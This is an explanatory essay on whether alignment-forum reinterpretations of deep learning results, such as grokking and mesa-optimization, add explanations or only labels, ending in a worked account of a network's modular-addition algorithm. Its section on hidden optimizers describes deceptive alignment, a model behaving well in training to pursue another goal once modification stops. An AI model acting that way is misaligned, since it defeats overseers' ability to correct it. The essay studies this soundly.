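# Academic deep learning results reinterpreted by alignment forum researchers: new explanations or new labels?

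## What does it mean for alignment researchers to reinterpret an academic result?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including future systems far more capable than present ones, do what their designers and users intend. Much of it appears first on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum ("the forums"). Since about 2019, people who write there have repeatedly reinterpreted findings from mainstream deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains large neural networks. In a reanalysis, they run new experiments on a published result and get measurements that the original paper did not contain. An alignment reading discusses what the result implies for alignment, without new experiments. Many posts mix the two within a few paragraphs, so a reader has to separate them to see which sentences are supported by data.

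### Networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless. During training, a program runs the network on examples, compares each output with the right answer, and combines the errors into a single number called the loss. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This repeats for thousands or millions of steps, without anyone writing down how to do the task.

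A large enough network can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them (the training loss) is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore also compute the loss on examples held back from training, called the test loss. A network generalizes if both losses are low. Several of the findings that interested forum researchers are unusual patterns in training and test performance. In grokking, for instance, a network's test accuracy stays poor long after its training accuracy is near perfect, and then climbs.

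Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data but give different outputs on other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes training produce one of these settings rather than another. Engineers add some of this bias on purpose, for example through weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. Some also comes from the network's design without anyone having chosen it.

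Most of the networks in these debates are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or moves in a board game, and usually learns to predict the next one. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while the other main kind of layer works on each position separately. A last step turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, vary with the input.

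### Looking inside a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and activations to work out which algorithm it runs. Neel Nanda, who did much of the forum work on grokking and on the game-playing network Othello-GPT, compared this to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file on the podcast AXRP in 2023. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test it.

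Single neurons, the obvious parts of a network to study, are hard to interpret because the same neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers instead look for circuits, groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Many also expect a network to store each feature of its input as a direction in the space of activations, so that a suitable weighted sum of activations is large when the feature is present. This expectation is called the linear representation hypothesis.

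A probe is a small classifier trained to read one fact from a network's activations, such as whether a given square of a game board is empty. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the network has represented the fact in a fairly simple form. A more flexible probe might compute part of the answer itself. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, warn that a probe's score can depend more on what the probe can learn than on what the network contains. Language researchers had met this problem years earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that in poorly controlled experiments many probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones.

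Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in the network. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers edit activations or weights and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The standard method is activation patching, which Bereska and Gavves illustrate with two landmarks. Researchers run the network on a prompt about the Colosseum and store its activations. They then run it on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which it answers with "Paris", and repeat that run with one stored activation from the Colosseum prompt pasted in. If the answer changes to "Rome", the patched component carries information about location. Patching in this direction tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer "Rome", while pasting an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether the component is necessary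 for that answer.

### The forums and how they publish

The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is a selective layer on top of LessWrong, an open discussion site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) says the design balances letting newcomers take part with giving established researchers room for specialist discussion. According to the 2021 version of the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members could post without review. Other people's submissions are public on LessWrong while they wait up to three days for a decision, and rejected authors get at least one sentence of explanation. After that, quality control consists of votes and comments, which the page calls "peer review", in quotation marks.

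A paper submitted to a machine-learning conference goes to a few anonymous reviewers, who can ask for more experiments or a comparison with earlier work, and whose decision takes months. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began inviting submissions in 2026, describe conference reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. They say that posting online gets work out extremely fast, but that the feedback is so uneven that deep expert review often reaches only the most popular work. A commenter on *Publish or perish*, a forum post that urges alignment researchers to write for academia, had moved over from neuroscience and called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". Another commenter thought reviewers would quickly demolish some of what passes for progress on the forums, because it was half thought through or duplicated work the researchers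 had never heard of.

The forum literature was already large in 2022. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, where most machine-learning papers appear before peer review or without it. The posts had one author or a team of fewer than five, partly because the site was late to allow co-authors. Theoretical work tended to appear on the Forum and applied work on arXiv, but a map of all the texts by similarity showed no sharp boundary between the two.

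Readers' tastes probably shape the posts as well. The Forum's team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see different kinds of content, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). Machine-learning research aimed at alignment averaged 4.2, while interesting technical ideas with clearly no connection to alignment averaged 2.2. Someone who has discovered something new about an odd training curve therefore has a reason to add a paragraph on what it means for alignment, even if the experiment is only distantly related.

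### Hidden optimizers and deceptive models

Many of the questions that forum writers brought to deep learning go back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent fits this definition, but a bottle cap does not, because it keeps water in the bottle without running a search. If gradient descent produces a network that itself runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"), and its objective may differ from the one its programmers trained it on. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might have learned to head for doors or for red things.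 Its training score would be the same either way, and the difference would show up only in a maze with blue doors.

The definition of a mesa-optimizer concerns internal structure, so researchers have to examine a network's internals to establish that it is one. Its behaviour, whether good or bad, is not enough evidence.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of why training might produce such networks. Suppose a task comes in *N* variants that each need a completely different policy, and gradient descent has *P* bits of selection to spend. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f(x)* of them. The remainder has to be shared out over all the variants, so the total available for any one variant is

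(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks toward zero but the second does not, because the network can apply its whole search to whichever variant it faces. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that search. The model makes many questionable simplifications, as its authors concede.

Deceptive alignment is the hypothesized case of a model that behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal. The paper's example is a robot on a three-by-three grid that runs for five episodes, with training updates only after the first two. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible, and it is assumed to know all this. If it goes to B straight away, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the other three. The paper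 lists three conditions for this to happen in a real system. The model's objective must extend across training updates, the model must represent the fact that training selects for something and roughly what that is, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

Inductive bias became an alignment question in the same way. During training, the deceptive robot and an obedient one make the same moves and get the same loss, so if training reliably produces one of them, the reason must be the inductive bias of the training method. Hubinger and colleagues expected nearly all training methods to favour simple solutions. They thought this would make mesa-optimizers more likely, since a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter to write down than every turn of one long maze. They also expected that some wrong objective would usually be simpler than the right one.

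"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) relies on argument and presents no trained network as an example. The paper's reasons are that mesa-optimization would mostly arise in more advanced systems and would be hard to recognise without better tools or a sharper definition of "optimizer". When academic groups then published findings about what networks contain, or about which solutions training tends to find, forum readers already had a theory that needed data.

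### Measurements and readings

In some of the best-known cases, forum researchers largely contributed new measurements. After OpenAI researchers reported grokking, Nanda worked out the algorithm used by a small transformer that had grokked addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its makers used non-linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations, a sign of a world model (an internal representation of whatever produces the data). Nanda showed that linear probes could also read the board state. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models where many weight settings compute the same function, gave researchers around the forums new quantities to measure during training.

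In other cases, the alignment interpretation came first. Forum writers took double descent, the finding that test error can rise and then fall again as networks get bigger, as a clue to inductive bias. They did the same with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network already contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task almost as well on its own. When experiments found networks that seemed to learn or plan while processing a single input, forum writers naturally asked whether these were mesa-optimizers.

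Anyone with the model's weights can repeat a reanalysis and may get different numbers. An alignment reading can be wrong even if every repetition of the experiment succeeds, because the doubtful part is the step from the experiment to the conclusion. For example, experiments show that a linear probe finds the pieces on an Othello board, but no further work on Othello boards would settle whether people will be able to read the plans of a much larger system in the same way. Under a related submission rule, the Alignment Journal rejects without review interpretability papers that report what someone found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

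### Who is "forum" and who is "academic"

The words "academic" and "alignment" describe venues better than people. Grokking, the "academic" result, came from a company. Nanda had worked at Anthropic and then independently, and was about to join DeepMind when his AXRP interview came out. The Alignment Forum's FAQ lists members at OpenAI, DeepMind, nonprofits and university centres. Sharkey and colleagues have affiliations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, lectured at the University of Melbourne before becoming head of research at Timaeus, an alignment research organisation. He has a profile on both forums.

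Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Nanda told AXRP that speeding up capabilities was by far his strongest guess at how his own work might do harm. Much of the work later went to conferences, and the grokking and Othello-GPT analyses both became papers with university co-authors. This brought forum researchers into contact with academics who had studied language models for years, some of whom complained that the newcomers were reinventing published methods. By then, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, "mechanistic interpretability" had four meanings. Two describe a kind of research, one covers all interpretability work, and one means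 only that the authors came from a particular community.

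## How can an explanation be told from a new label?

The academics who accused forum researchers of reinventing published methods made a version of an old complaint, that a new word can pass for a new explanation. The standard example comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). In a mock medical examination, the doctors ask a student why opium makes people sleep. He answers in comic Latin that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The doctors applaud and admit him to the profession.

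Most philosophers agree that this is a bad answer, but they disagree about why. Elanor Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* distinguishes four complaints. The answer may be circular, since having a dormitive virtue could just mean reliably putting people to sleep. If it means something more, the virtue is mysterious, because nobody can detect it except through the sleep. The answer also leaves out the causal process, and a power to cause sleep seems too specific to be a basic feature of the world. Taylor does give the student some credit for pointing to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings, which tells the doctors where to look for the cause.

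With a small addition, the doctor's answer could have been the start of a theory. In an example that Gregory (1996) found on the internet and repeated in *Right Author, Wrong Play*, the doctor suspects that shaking the powder with ether and water would extract and concentrate the dormitive virtue. He could be wrong, because the extract might not put anyone to sleep. In the early nineteenth century, the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine, a sleep-inducing substance, from opium.

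### Fake explanations

The best-known treatment of this problem on LessWrong is *Fake Explanations*, by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He retells a joke in which an instructor turns around a metal plate next to a hot radiator before physics students come in, so the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students, who don't know the plate was turned, suggest air currents or strange metals, and Yudkowsky imagines one of them stammering something about heat conduction.

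The student could have given the same answer, "heat conduction", if the near side had been warm. An explanation that fits every outcome equally well gives no information about which one to expect. One commenter protested that heat conduction is part of the true answer, so the student at least knew where to start. But another commenter wrote that the words stand for a set of equations, and anyone who knows those equations can see that conduction would not make the far side warmer. A physicist could measure the plate at several points over time and work out that somebody had turned it two and a half minutes earlier. "Heat conduction" is therefore only a label when the student says it, though a physicist can use it as an explanation. Terms such as "world model" and "mesa-optimizer" can also be used in either way.

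Yudkowsky's other example, in *Fake Causality*, is phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things. A chemist would watch a flame go out in a closed container and then explain that the air had become saturated with phlogiston. According to Yudkowsky, nobody used the theory to predict what a flame would do. This is a little unfair to the chemists, because the theory did have some content. As a commenter pointed out, it implied that phlogiston had mass, and chemists abandoned it after weighing things showed that this was false.

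### What philosophers expect of an explanation

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, asked when one theory is better than another if known facts contradict both. Building on Karl Popper's work, he answered that the better theory forbids more observable states of affairs, and experiments confirm some of this extra content. He called a series of theories progressive if each one improves on the last in this way, and degenerating if not. He also described "linguistic reinterpretation", in which people escape a counterexample without learning anything. They change what their words mean, so that the contradiction goes away and the theory forbids less than before.

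One of Lakatos's favourite cases was Halley's comet, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate the comet's orbit from part of its path, and it came back when and where he had predicted. Without Newton's theory, astronomers could at best have noticed that a comet appeared at regular intervals. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxists who explained afterwards why the first socialist revolution had taken place in industrially backward Russia, although their theory had predicted that it would happen in the most developed society.

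The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes James Woodward's account, in which *C* causes *E* if some intervention on *C* that affects *E* only through *C* would change *E*. To explain *E*, one gives the actual value of *C* and a general rule connecting the two. The rule must also give the value *E* would have had if *C* had been different. Woodward calls questions about such alternatives "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

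The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At distance *r* from a wire with charge density *λ*, its strength is

*E* = *λ* / (2π*ε*₀*r*)

where *ε*₀ is a constant. Coulomb's law, the basic law of the force between charges, lets a physicist derive this formula, and also calculate what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The colour of the wire does not belong in the explanation, since painting it would not change the field. For the same reason, a man's failure to become pregnant has nothing to do with the birth control pills he takes.

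Rules of this kind can hold over a wide or narrow range of interventions. Newton's law of gravitation holds for a very wide range of masses and distances, whereas Hooke's law gives the force of a spring correctly only until someone stretches the spring too far. An account of a small network can be correct in the same limited way.

Philip Kitcher thought that scientists explain by unifying. They use the same few patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many different phenomena, which leaves fewer facts that they simply have to accept. Newton's mechanics, for example, covers comets, tides and falling stones. Kitcher saw that unification can also be trivial. From "God wants it to be the case that *P*" and "whatever God wants is the case", one can derive any *P*, and so unify everything with a single argument. He therefore required the patterns to be stringent, meaning that they must restrict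 what one can put into them. This requirement matters for alignment vocabulary because someone who is prepared to call any learned regularity a "goal" can unify all of machine learning just as trivially.

Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation answers a question and that the question depends on the context, so no single relation between a theory and a fact makes the theory an explanation of the fact. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is the question of why an electrical conductor is warped. It may mean "why this conductor and not that one?" or "why now and not before?", and the answers differ. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limit on what may count as a relevant answer, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the position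 of the stars. His point about questions is still useful here, because a machine-learning researcher may want to know why a network's test accuracy rose late in training, while an alignment researcher may want to know whether a network could hide its goals, and a good answer to the first question may not answer the second.

### Five working tests

The following five tests are compiled from the work of Lakatos, Woodward, Kitcher and Yudkowsky, though none of these philosophers proposed the tests himself. The later sections apply the tests to specific cases.

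1. Prediction: did anyone use the new description to predict a result before observing it?
2. Intervention: does it identify something that people can change, with the effect they expected?
3. Rivals: does the evidence for it rule out a competing account?
4. Deletion: if someone replaces the alignment vocabulary with plain words, does any claim disappear?
5. Uptake: have other people used it to get further results?

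The first three are about explanatory content, meaning what a claim lets people predict, change or rule out that they could not before. Prediction and rivals come mainly from Lakatos, and intervention from Woodward.

Ruling out a rival explanation is hard because every experiment relies on assumptions about the equipment. Lakatos gives the example of William Prout, who held that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms, so that atomic weights must be whole numbers. Jean Stas then measured the atomic weight of chlorine as 35.5. This seemed to refute Prout, but it assumed that the gas Stas weighed was a single pure substance. Chemists believed it was, because it had been through all of their purification procedures, but ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with different weights. Similarly, when a probe fails to find something in a network, the network may not contain it or the probe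 may be the wrong kind.

The deletion test, which is based on the dormitive virtue joke, restates an account without its new vocabulary. If every claim survives, the vocabulary was a label. If a claim is lost, the vocabulary added that claim, which then needs its own evidence. The uptake test draws on Kitcher's interest in how many phenomena an account covers and Lakatos's habit of judging a series of theories over time. An account passes only if someone has used the new description to measure, build or prove something, so citations alone are not enough.

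### The tests on an invented example

Suppose a university group trains a small network to sort photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe. It correctly sorts 97% of new photographs from the greenhouse where the group collected its training data, but only 55% from a second greenhouse. The group publishes the result without explaining the drop.

A forum writer notices that in the photographs from the first greenhouse, the ripe tomatoes are in blue crates and the unripe ones are still on the vine. In those from the second greenhouse, all the tomatoes are in crates. The writer posts an explanation: "The network was trained to want ripe tomatoes, but what it really wants is crates." In the same post, the writer predicts that the network will classify green tomatoes as ripe if they are in a crate. The writer then takes 100 photographs of green tomatoes in crates, and the network classifies 91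 of them as ripe, so the post passes the prediction test.

Next, the writer finds a direction in the network's activations that tracks whether a crate is in the picture, and removes that direction. Accuracy in the second greenhouse rises from 55% to 88%, so the post also passes the intervention test.

The university group had privately suspected that the second greenhouse's cheap camera caused the errors. But the writer took the 100 crate photographs with the good camera, and the network still got them wrong. It also gets 94 out of 100 right on the cheap camera's photographs of green tomatoes on the vine. A bad camera cannot account for this pattern, so the post has ruled out a rival explanation.

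The sentence about what the network wants does less well on the deletion test. If "relies on crates" replaces "wants crates", the prediction is the same, the edit works for the same reason and the camera is still not the cause, so "wants" was a label. It might have been more than that if the writer had used it to mean an internal search toward an objective, which is how Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer. Then someone could have looked for a search inside the network and perhaps found none.

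But suppose the post ends with a warning that a more capable network would conceal its preference for crates until people stopped checking it. This claim does disappear if the post is reworded to say only that the network relies on crates. It is a claim about deceptive alignment and needs to go through the tests separately. The tomato experiments did not test it. Nobody predicted concealment and then saw it, or edited a network to produce or prevent it, and the results are just as likely if no network ever conceals anything. The post therefore contains a good reanalysis and an alignment reading that the reanalysis does not support.

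Two years later, forty other posts cite this one as an illustration of a network with the wrong goal, and none of them contains a new measurement. Meanwhile, an agricultural laboratory tries the same test on a machine that sorts apples. It moves the fruit from trays to crates, finds a similar fault and fixes it. The laboratory takes up the idea that a network may rely on the container, along with a way to check, without needing the word "wants".

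### The case for productive reframing

The strongest objection to all this, which some forum writers raise, is that a few of the most useful ideas in physics were at first only new ways of stating what physicists already knew. Isaac Newton described motion in terms of forces. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange restated Newton's theory in terms of energy, without adding any new predictions about moving bodies.

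A pendulum shows what changed. Suppose a weight of mass *m* hangs on a light rod of length *l*, at an angle *θ* from the vertical. In Newton's version, one lists the forces on the weight, including the pull of the rod, and works out their combined effect. In Lagrange's version, one writes down a single quantity, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

*L* = ½*ml*²(d*θ*/d*t*)² + *mgl* cos *θ*

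where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A standard rule then turns *L* into the equation of motion:

d²*θ*/d*t*² = −(*g*/*l*) sin *θ*

Newton's method gives the same equation, but it has to account for the pull of the rod. Leaving that pull out of the calculation saves little work for one pendulum but a great deal for several pendulums hanging from one another.

Potential energy also began as a way to save work. One can describe the gravity between many bodies by calculating three components of force for each body. Lagrange instead used one function of all their positions and differentiated it to get the forces. The function contained no new facts about gravity, but physicists later built quantum mechanics and quantum electrodynamics on the reformulations of mechanics by Lagrange and, in the nineteenth century, William Rowan Hamilton.

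The general argument is that people do not see all the consequences of what they know. A theory may imply something that nobody notices for a century because the calculation is too long or nobody thinks to try it. A new formulation can make the calculation short or the idea obvious. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce came to a similar view of the dormitive virtue, in a passage reproduced in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009). He had once thought that turning "opium puts people to sleep" into "opium has a dormitive virtue" was an empty change of language. While analysing mathematical reasoning, he found that almost every really helpful move in mathematics involves this kind of step from a description to an abstract noun, though he still did not think that the student had explained anything.

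This objection seriously weakens the prediction test, which Lagrange's mechanics would have failed when it was published in 1788. A recent reframing that has predicted nothing new may be worthless or very useful, and the test cannot distinguish these cases. The deletion test has a similar weakness, because it finds hidden claims but misses useful shortcuts. Deleting Lagrange's vocabulary removes a method but leaves every claim about the pendulum intact. It also makes no sense to ask whether Lagrange's version rules out Newton's, since the two are equivalent.

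The intervention test still applies to anyone who claims to have found a cause. A person who writes that a network relies on crates is making a claim about what would happen if the crates were removed, whereas Lagrange did not claim to have discovered a new force. The uptake test also still applies, and it matters most for a pure reframing. Lagrange's mechanics was valuable because of the physics that other people did with it.

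The comparison also has limits. Lagrange's translation was exact, and anyone could check that the two versions gave the same equations. "The network wants crates" has no exact translation, so readers may take it to imply things that "relies on crates" does not, such as planning or concealment. The historical examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the reformulations that worked and nobody has counted the ones that produced nothing useful. The alignment researcher Stephen Casper, who accuses interpretability researchers in the alignment community of renaming known ideas, thinks that some of their reframings have done harm.

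### Where the tests can mislead

Hindsight is the most obvious danger. Yudkowsky explains in *Fake Causality* how honest people can count the same evidence twice. A chemist sees that fire is hot, and this makes phlogiston more believable. Later the chemist thinks of phlogiston as what makes fire hot, and counts the heat as a successful prediction. To avoid this, researchers can write down their predictions before the experiment, as happened before one of the Othello-GPT results. That only helps if someone also keeps track of the failures, because with so many posts on the forums, some predictions are bound to come true by luck.

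But a rule that only unknown facts count would be too harsh. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted in a way Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right shift, and most physicists counted this in its favour, although the fact was old. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed counting a known fact if the theory's central ideas had not been designed to explain it. Lakatos accepted the change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Zahar's rule would give a forum post credit for explaining a published training curve with an idea that came from somewhere else. Applying the rule requires finding out where the idea came from, and the author's memory may be the only evidence.

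Vague predictions pass too easily. Yudkowsky used the metal plate again in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an essay about the difference between a technical and a merely verbal understanding. One way to measure the difference is a scoring rule that a commenter on *Fake Explanations* recommended for multiple-choice exams. The forecaster gives each possible outcome a probability, and the score depends on the logarithm of the probability *p* given to the outcome that happens. With *n* possible outcomes, one version is

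score = log₂(*np*)

Suppose an experiment has eight possible outcomes. A forecaster who puts all the probability on one outcome and is right scores 3. One who spreads it evenly over four outcomes, including the right one, scores 1. Spreading it evenly over all eight scores 0, which is also the right score for the student's answer of "heat conduction". A forecaster who was certain of the wrong outcome scores minus infinity. A prediction that larger networks "may develop goals" excludes almost nothing, so it would score close to 0 even if some of them did.

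A verdict on a line of research can also change with time. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, concluded that research explaining IQ differences between groups by their environments was degenerating, and that the rival explanation by heredity was doing better. Thirteen years later James Flynn found large gains in test scores from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain these gains, and the environmental approach was now doing better. Lakatos had always allowed for such recoveries. He said that his method was for appraising research, not for advising scientists what to work on. Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard under which no one ever has to abandon a line of research is hard to distinguish from no standard at all. The same objection applies to the five tests. They can show that a description has explained nothing so far, but not that it is a mistake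 to keep working on it.

The uptake test has its own problem, because it can credit a framework with results that came from a technique. Salmon's example of the man on birth control pills illustrates this. He took the pills and did not become pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without them either. Similarly, a researcher who believes in a theory of hidden goals may edit some activations and discover how a network works. The discovery supports the theory only if the researcher needed the theory to make it. Nobody can repeat the work with the same researcher and no theory, but others may have used the technique without sharing the vocabulary. If they got the same results, those results probably came from the technique.

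The framework may still deserve credit for the choice of question. Lakatos thought that a good research programme includes hints about what to try next, which he called its positive heuristic. A researcher who had never worried about hidden goals might not have thought to look inside a tomato sorter.

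## What did reverse-engineering a small network add to grokking?

Grokking is a good first case for the five tests. Most of the forum work on it consists of measurements, and physicists outside the forums studied the same puzzle at about the same time, so their results provide a comparison.

### The original finding

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables, including one for division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock, with counting returning to 0 after 96. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

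Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly every training entry right. Its answers for the other half were no better than guesses and hardly improved over the first 100,000 steps. After almost a million steps, nearly all of those were correct too.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries to train on, removing 1% of the data increased the typical time the network needed to generalize by 40–50%. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to the training method. The team left weight decay out of the million-step run to show how late generalization could begin. On a few tables, including the one for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks only memorized, even with 95% of the entries.

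Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. The numbers lay around a circle in steps of 8 instead of 1. The paper did not explain how the network was adding, or what was changing inside it during the long stretch when its test accuracy stayed flat.

### What physicists had already explained

A group at MIT had part of the answer by May 2022. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied a simpler network that turns each input number into a list of numbers called an embedding, adds the two embeddings, and passes the sum to a second part called the decoder, which outputs the result.

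Suppose this network has learned from its training data that 6 + 8 = 14, and now has to work out 5 + 9. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input and must answer 14. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues could predict a network's accuracy on the whole table by counting how many of the possible parallelograms its embeddings formed.

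They also derived simplified equations for how the embeddings move during training. For addition with the numbers 0 to 9, the equations implied that the training data would usually determine the right arrangement only if it covered at least about 40% of the addition table. Real networks showed a sharp change at about the same point. Above it, they generalized faster with more data, as the equations also implied. By varying the learning rates and the weight decay, the group could get prompt generalization, grokking, pure memorization or a failure to learn anything. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced prompt generalization and those that produced memorization, and the group regarded it as a symptom of badly chosen settings. They also produced it on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits.

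This work already explained something about grokking, since it predicted a threshold and gave a way to remove the delay. But the simple network had addition built in. When the group trained a transformer to add modulo 53, its embeddings formed a circle just as it reached perfect test accuracy, and the group could not say how the rest of the transformer got from two points on a circle to a sum.

### Addition as rotation

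Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum answered this question in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, posted on the Alignment Forum in August 2022. Lieberum had reproduced grokking in a one-layer transformer and noticed that its activations rose and fell in regular waves, and Nanda worked out why.

Their main network adds two numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch. The network memorized the training pairs early on and generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

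The algorithm places the numbers around a circle. Choose a whole number *k*, called the frequency, and put the number *x* at the angle *wx*, where

*w* = 2π*k* / 113

Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so sums above 112 wrap around automatically. The network does this addition in three steps.

1. It converts the inputs *x* and *y* into cos(*wx*), sin(*wx*), cos(*wy*) and sin(*wy*).
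2. It multiplies these in pairs and combines the products, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*w*(*x* + *y*)) = cos(*wx*) cos(*wy*) − sin(*wx*) sin(*wy*)

   sin(*w*(*x* + *y*)) = sin(*wx*) cos(*wy*) + cos(*wx*) sin(*wy*)
3. For every candidate answer *z*, it computes a score, called a logit. With *s* standing for the sum *x* + *y*, the score is

   cos(*ws*) cos(*wz*) + sin(*ws*) sin(*wz*)

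   which, by a third identity, is the same as cos(*w*(*s* − *z*)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

Two of these steps are easy for a neural network. The first sounds hard, but there are only 113 possible inputs, and the embedding can simply store the cosine and sine for each. In the third, cos(*wz*) and sin(*wz*) are fixed numbers for each candidate, so the score is a weighted sum. The second step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The attention layer can do some of this, since it multiplies by its nature. The neurons do the rest approximately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero, and Nanda found that applying this rule to 0.5 + cos(*wx*) + cos(*wy*) gives roughly

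0.71 + 0.695 cos(*wx*) + 0.695 cos(*wy*) + 0.43 cos(*wx*) cos(*wy*)

The last term is one of the products the network needs. Other neurons contribute different mixtures, and the unwanted terms cancel when the output layer adds the mixtures together.

### Why one wave is not enough

The numbers are easier to follow modulo 7. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. With *k* = 1, the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

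cos(*w*(5 + 4)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(*w*(5 + 4)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

and these are the cosine and sine of the angle for 2. The table below gives the score of every candidate at each of the three possible frequencies.

| Candidate *z* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
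| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer, 2, the highest score, but its lead over the runner-up is only 0.38. Tripling the size of one wave would raise the lead to 1.13, while adding the three different waves raises it to 3.5. The lead grows more because every wave is highest at 2, but the waves have different values at the wrong answers.

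The problem is much worse modulo 113. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 with *k* = 35, so adding the two waves eliminates it. An answer wrong by 16 still scores high on both, but adding a third wave, with *k* = 52, lowers its total. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Networks that started from other random weights learned other frequencies, and nobody knew why they learned those particular ones.

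The algorithm also explains the circles in the earlier papers. If a network stores a cosine and a sine of the same frequency for each number, plotting one against the other gives a circle. The algorithm may explain the steps of 8 that Power and colleagues saw, too. Since 8 × 12 = 96, one less than 97, a wave with *k* = 12 puts numbers that differ by 8 next to each other on the circle.

### Evidence from the weights

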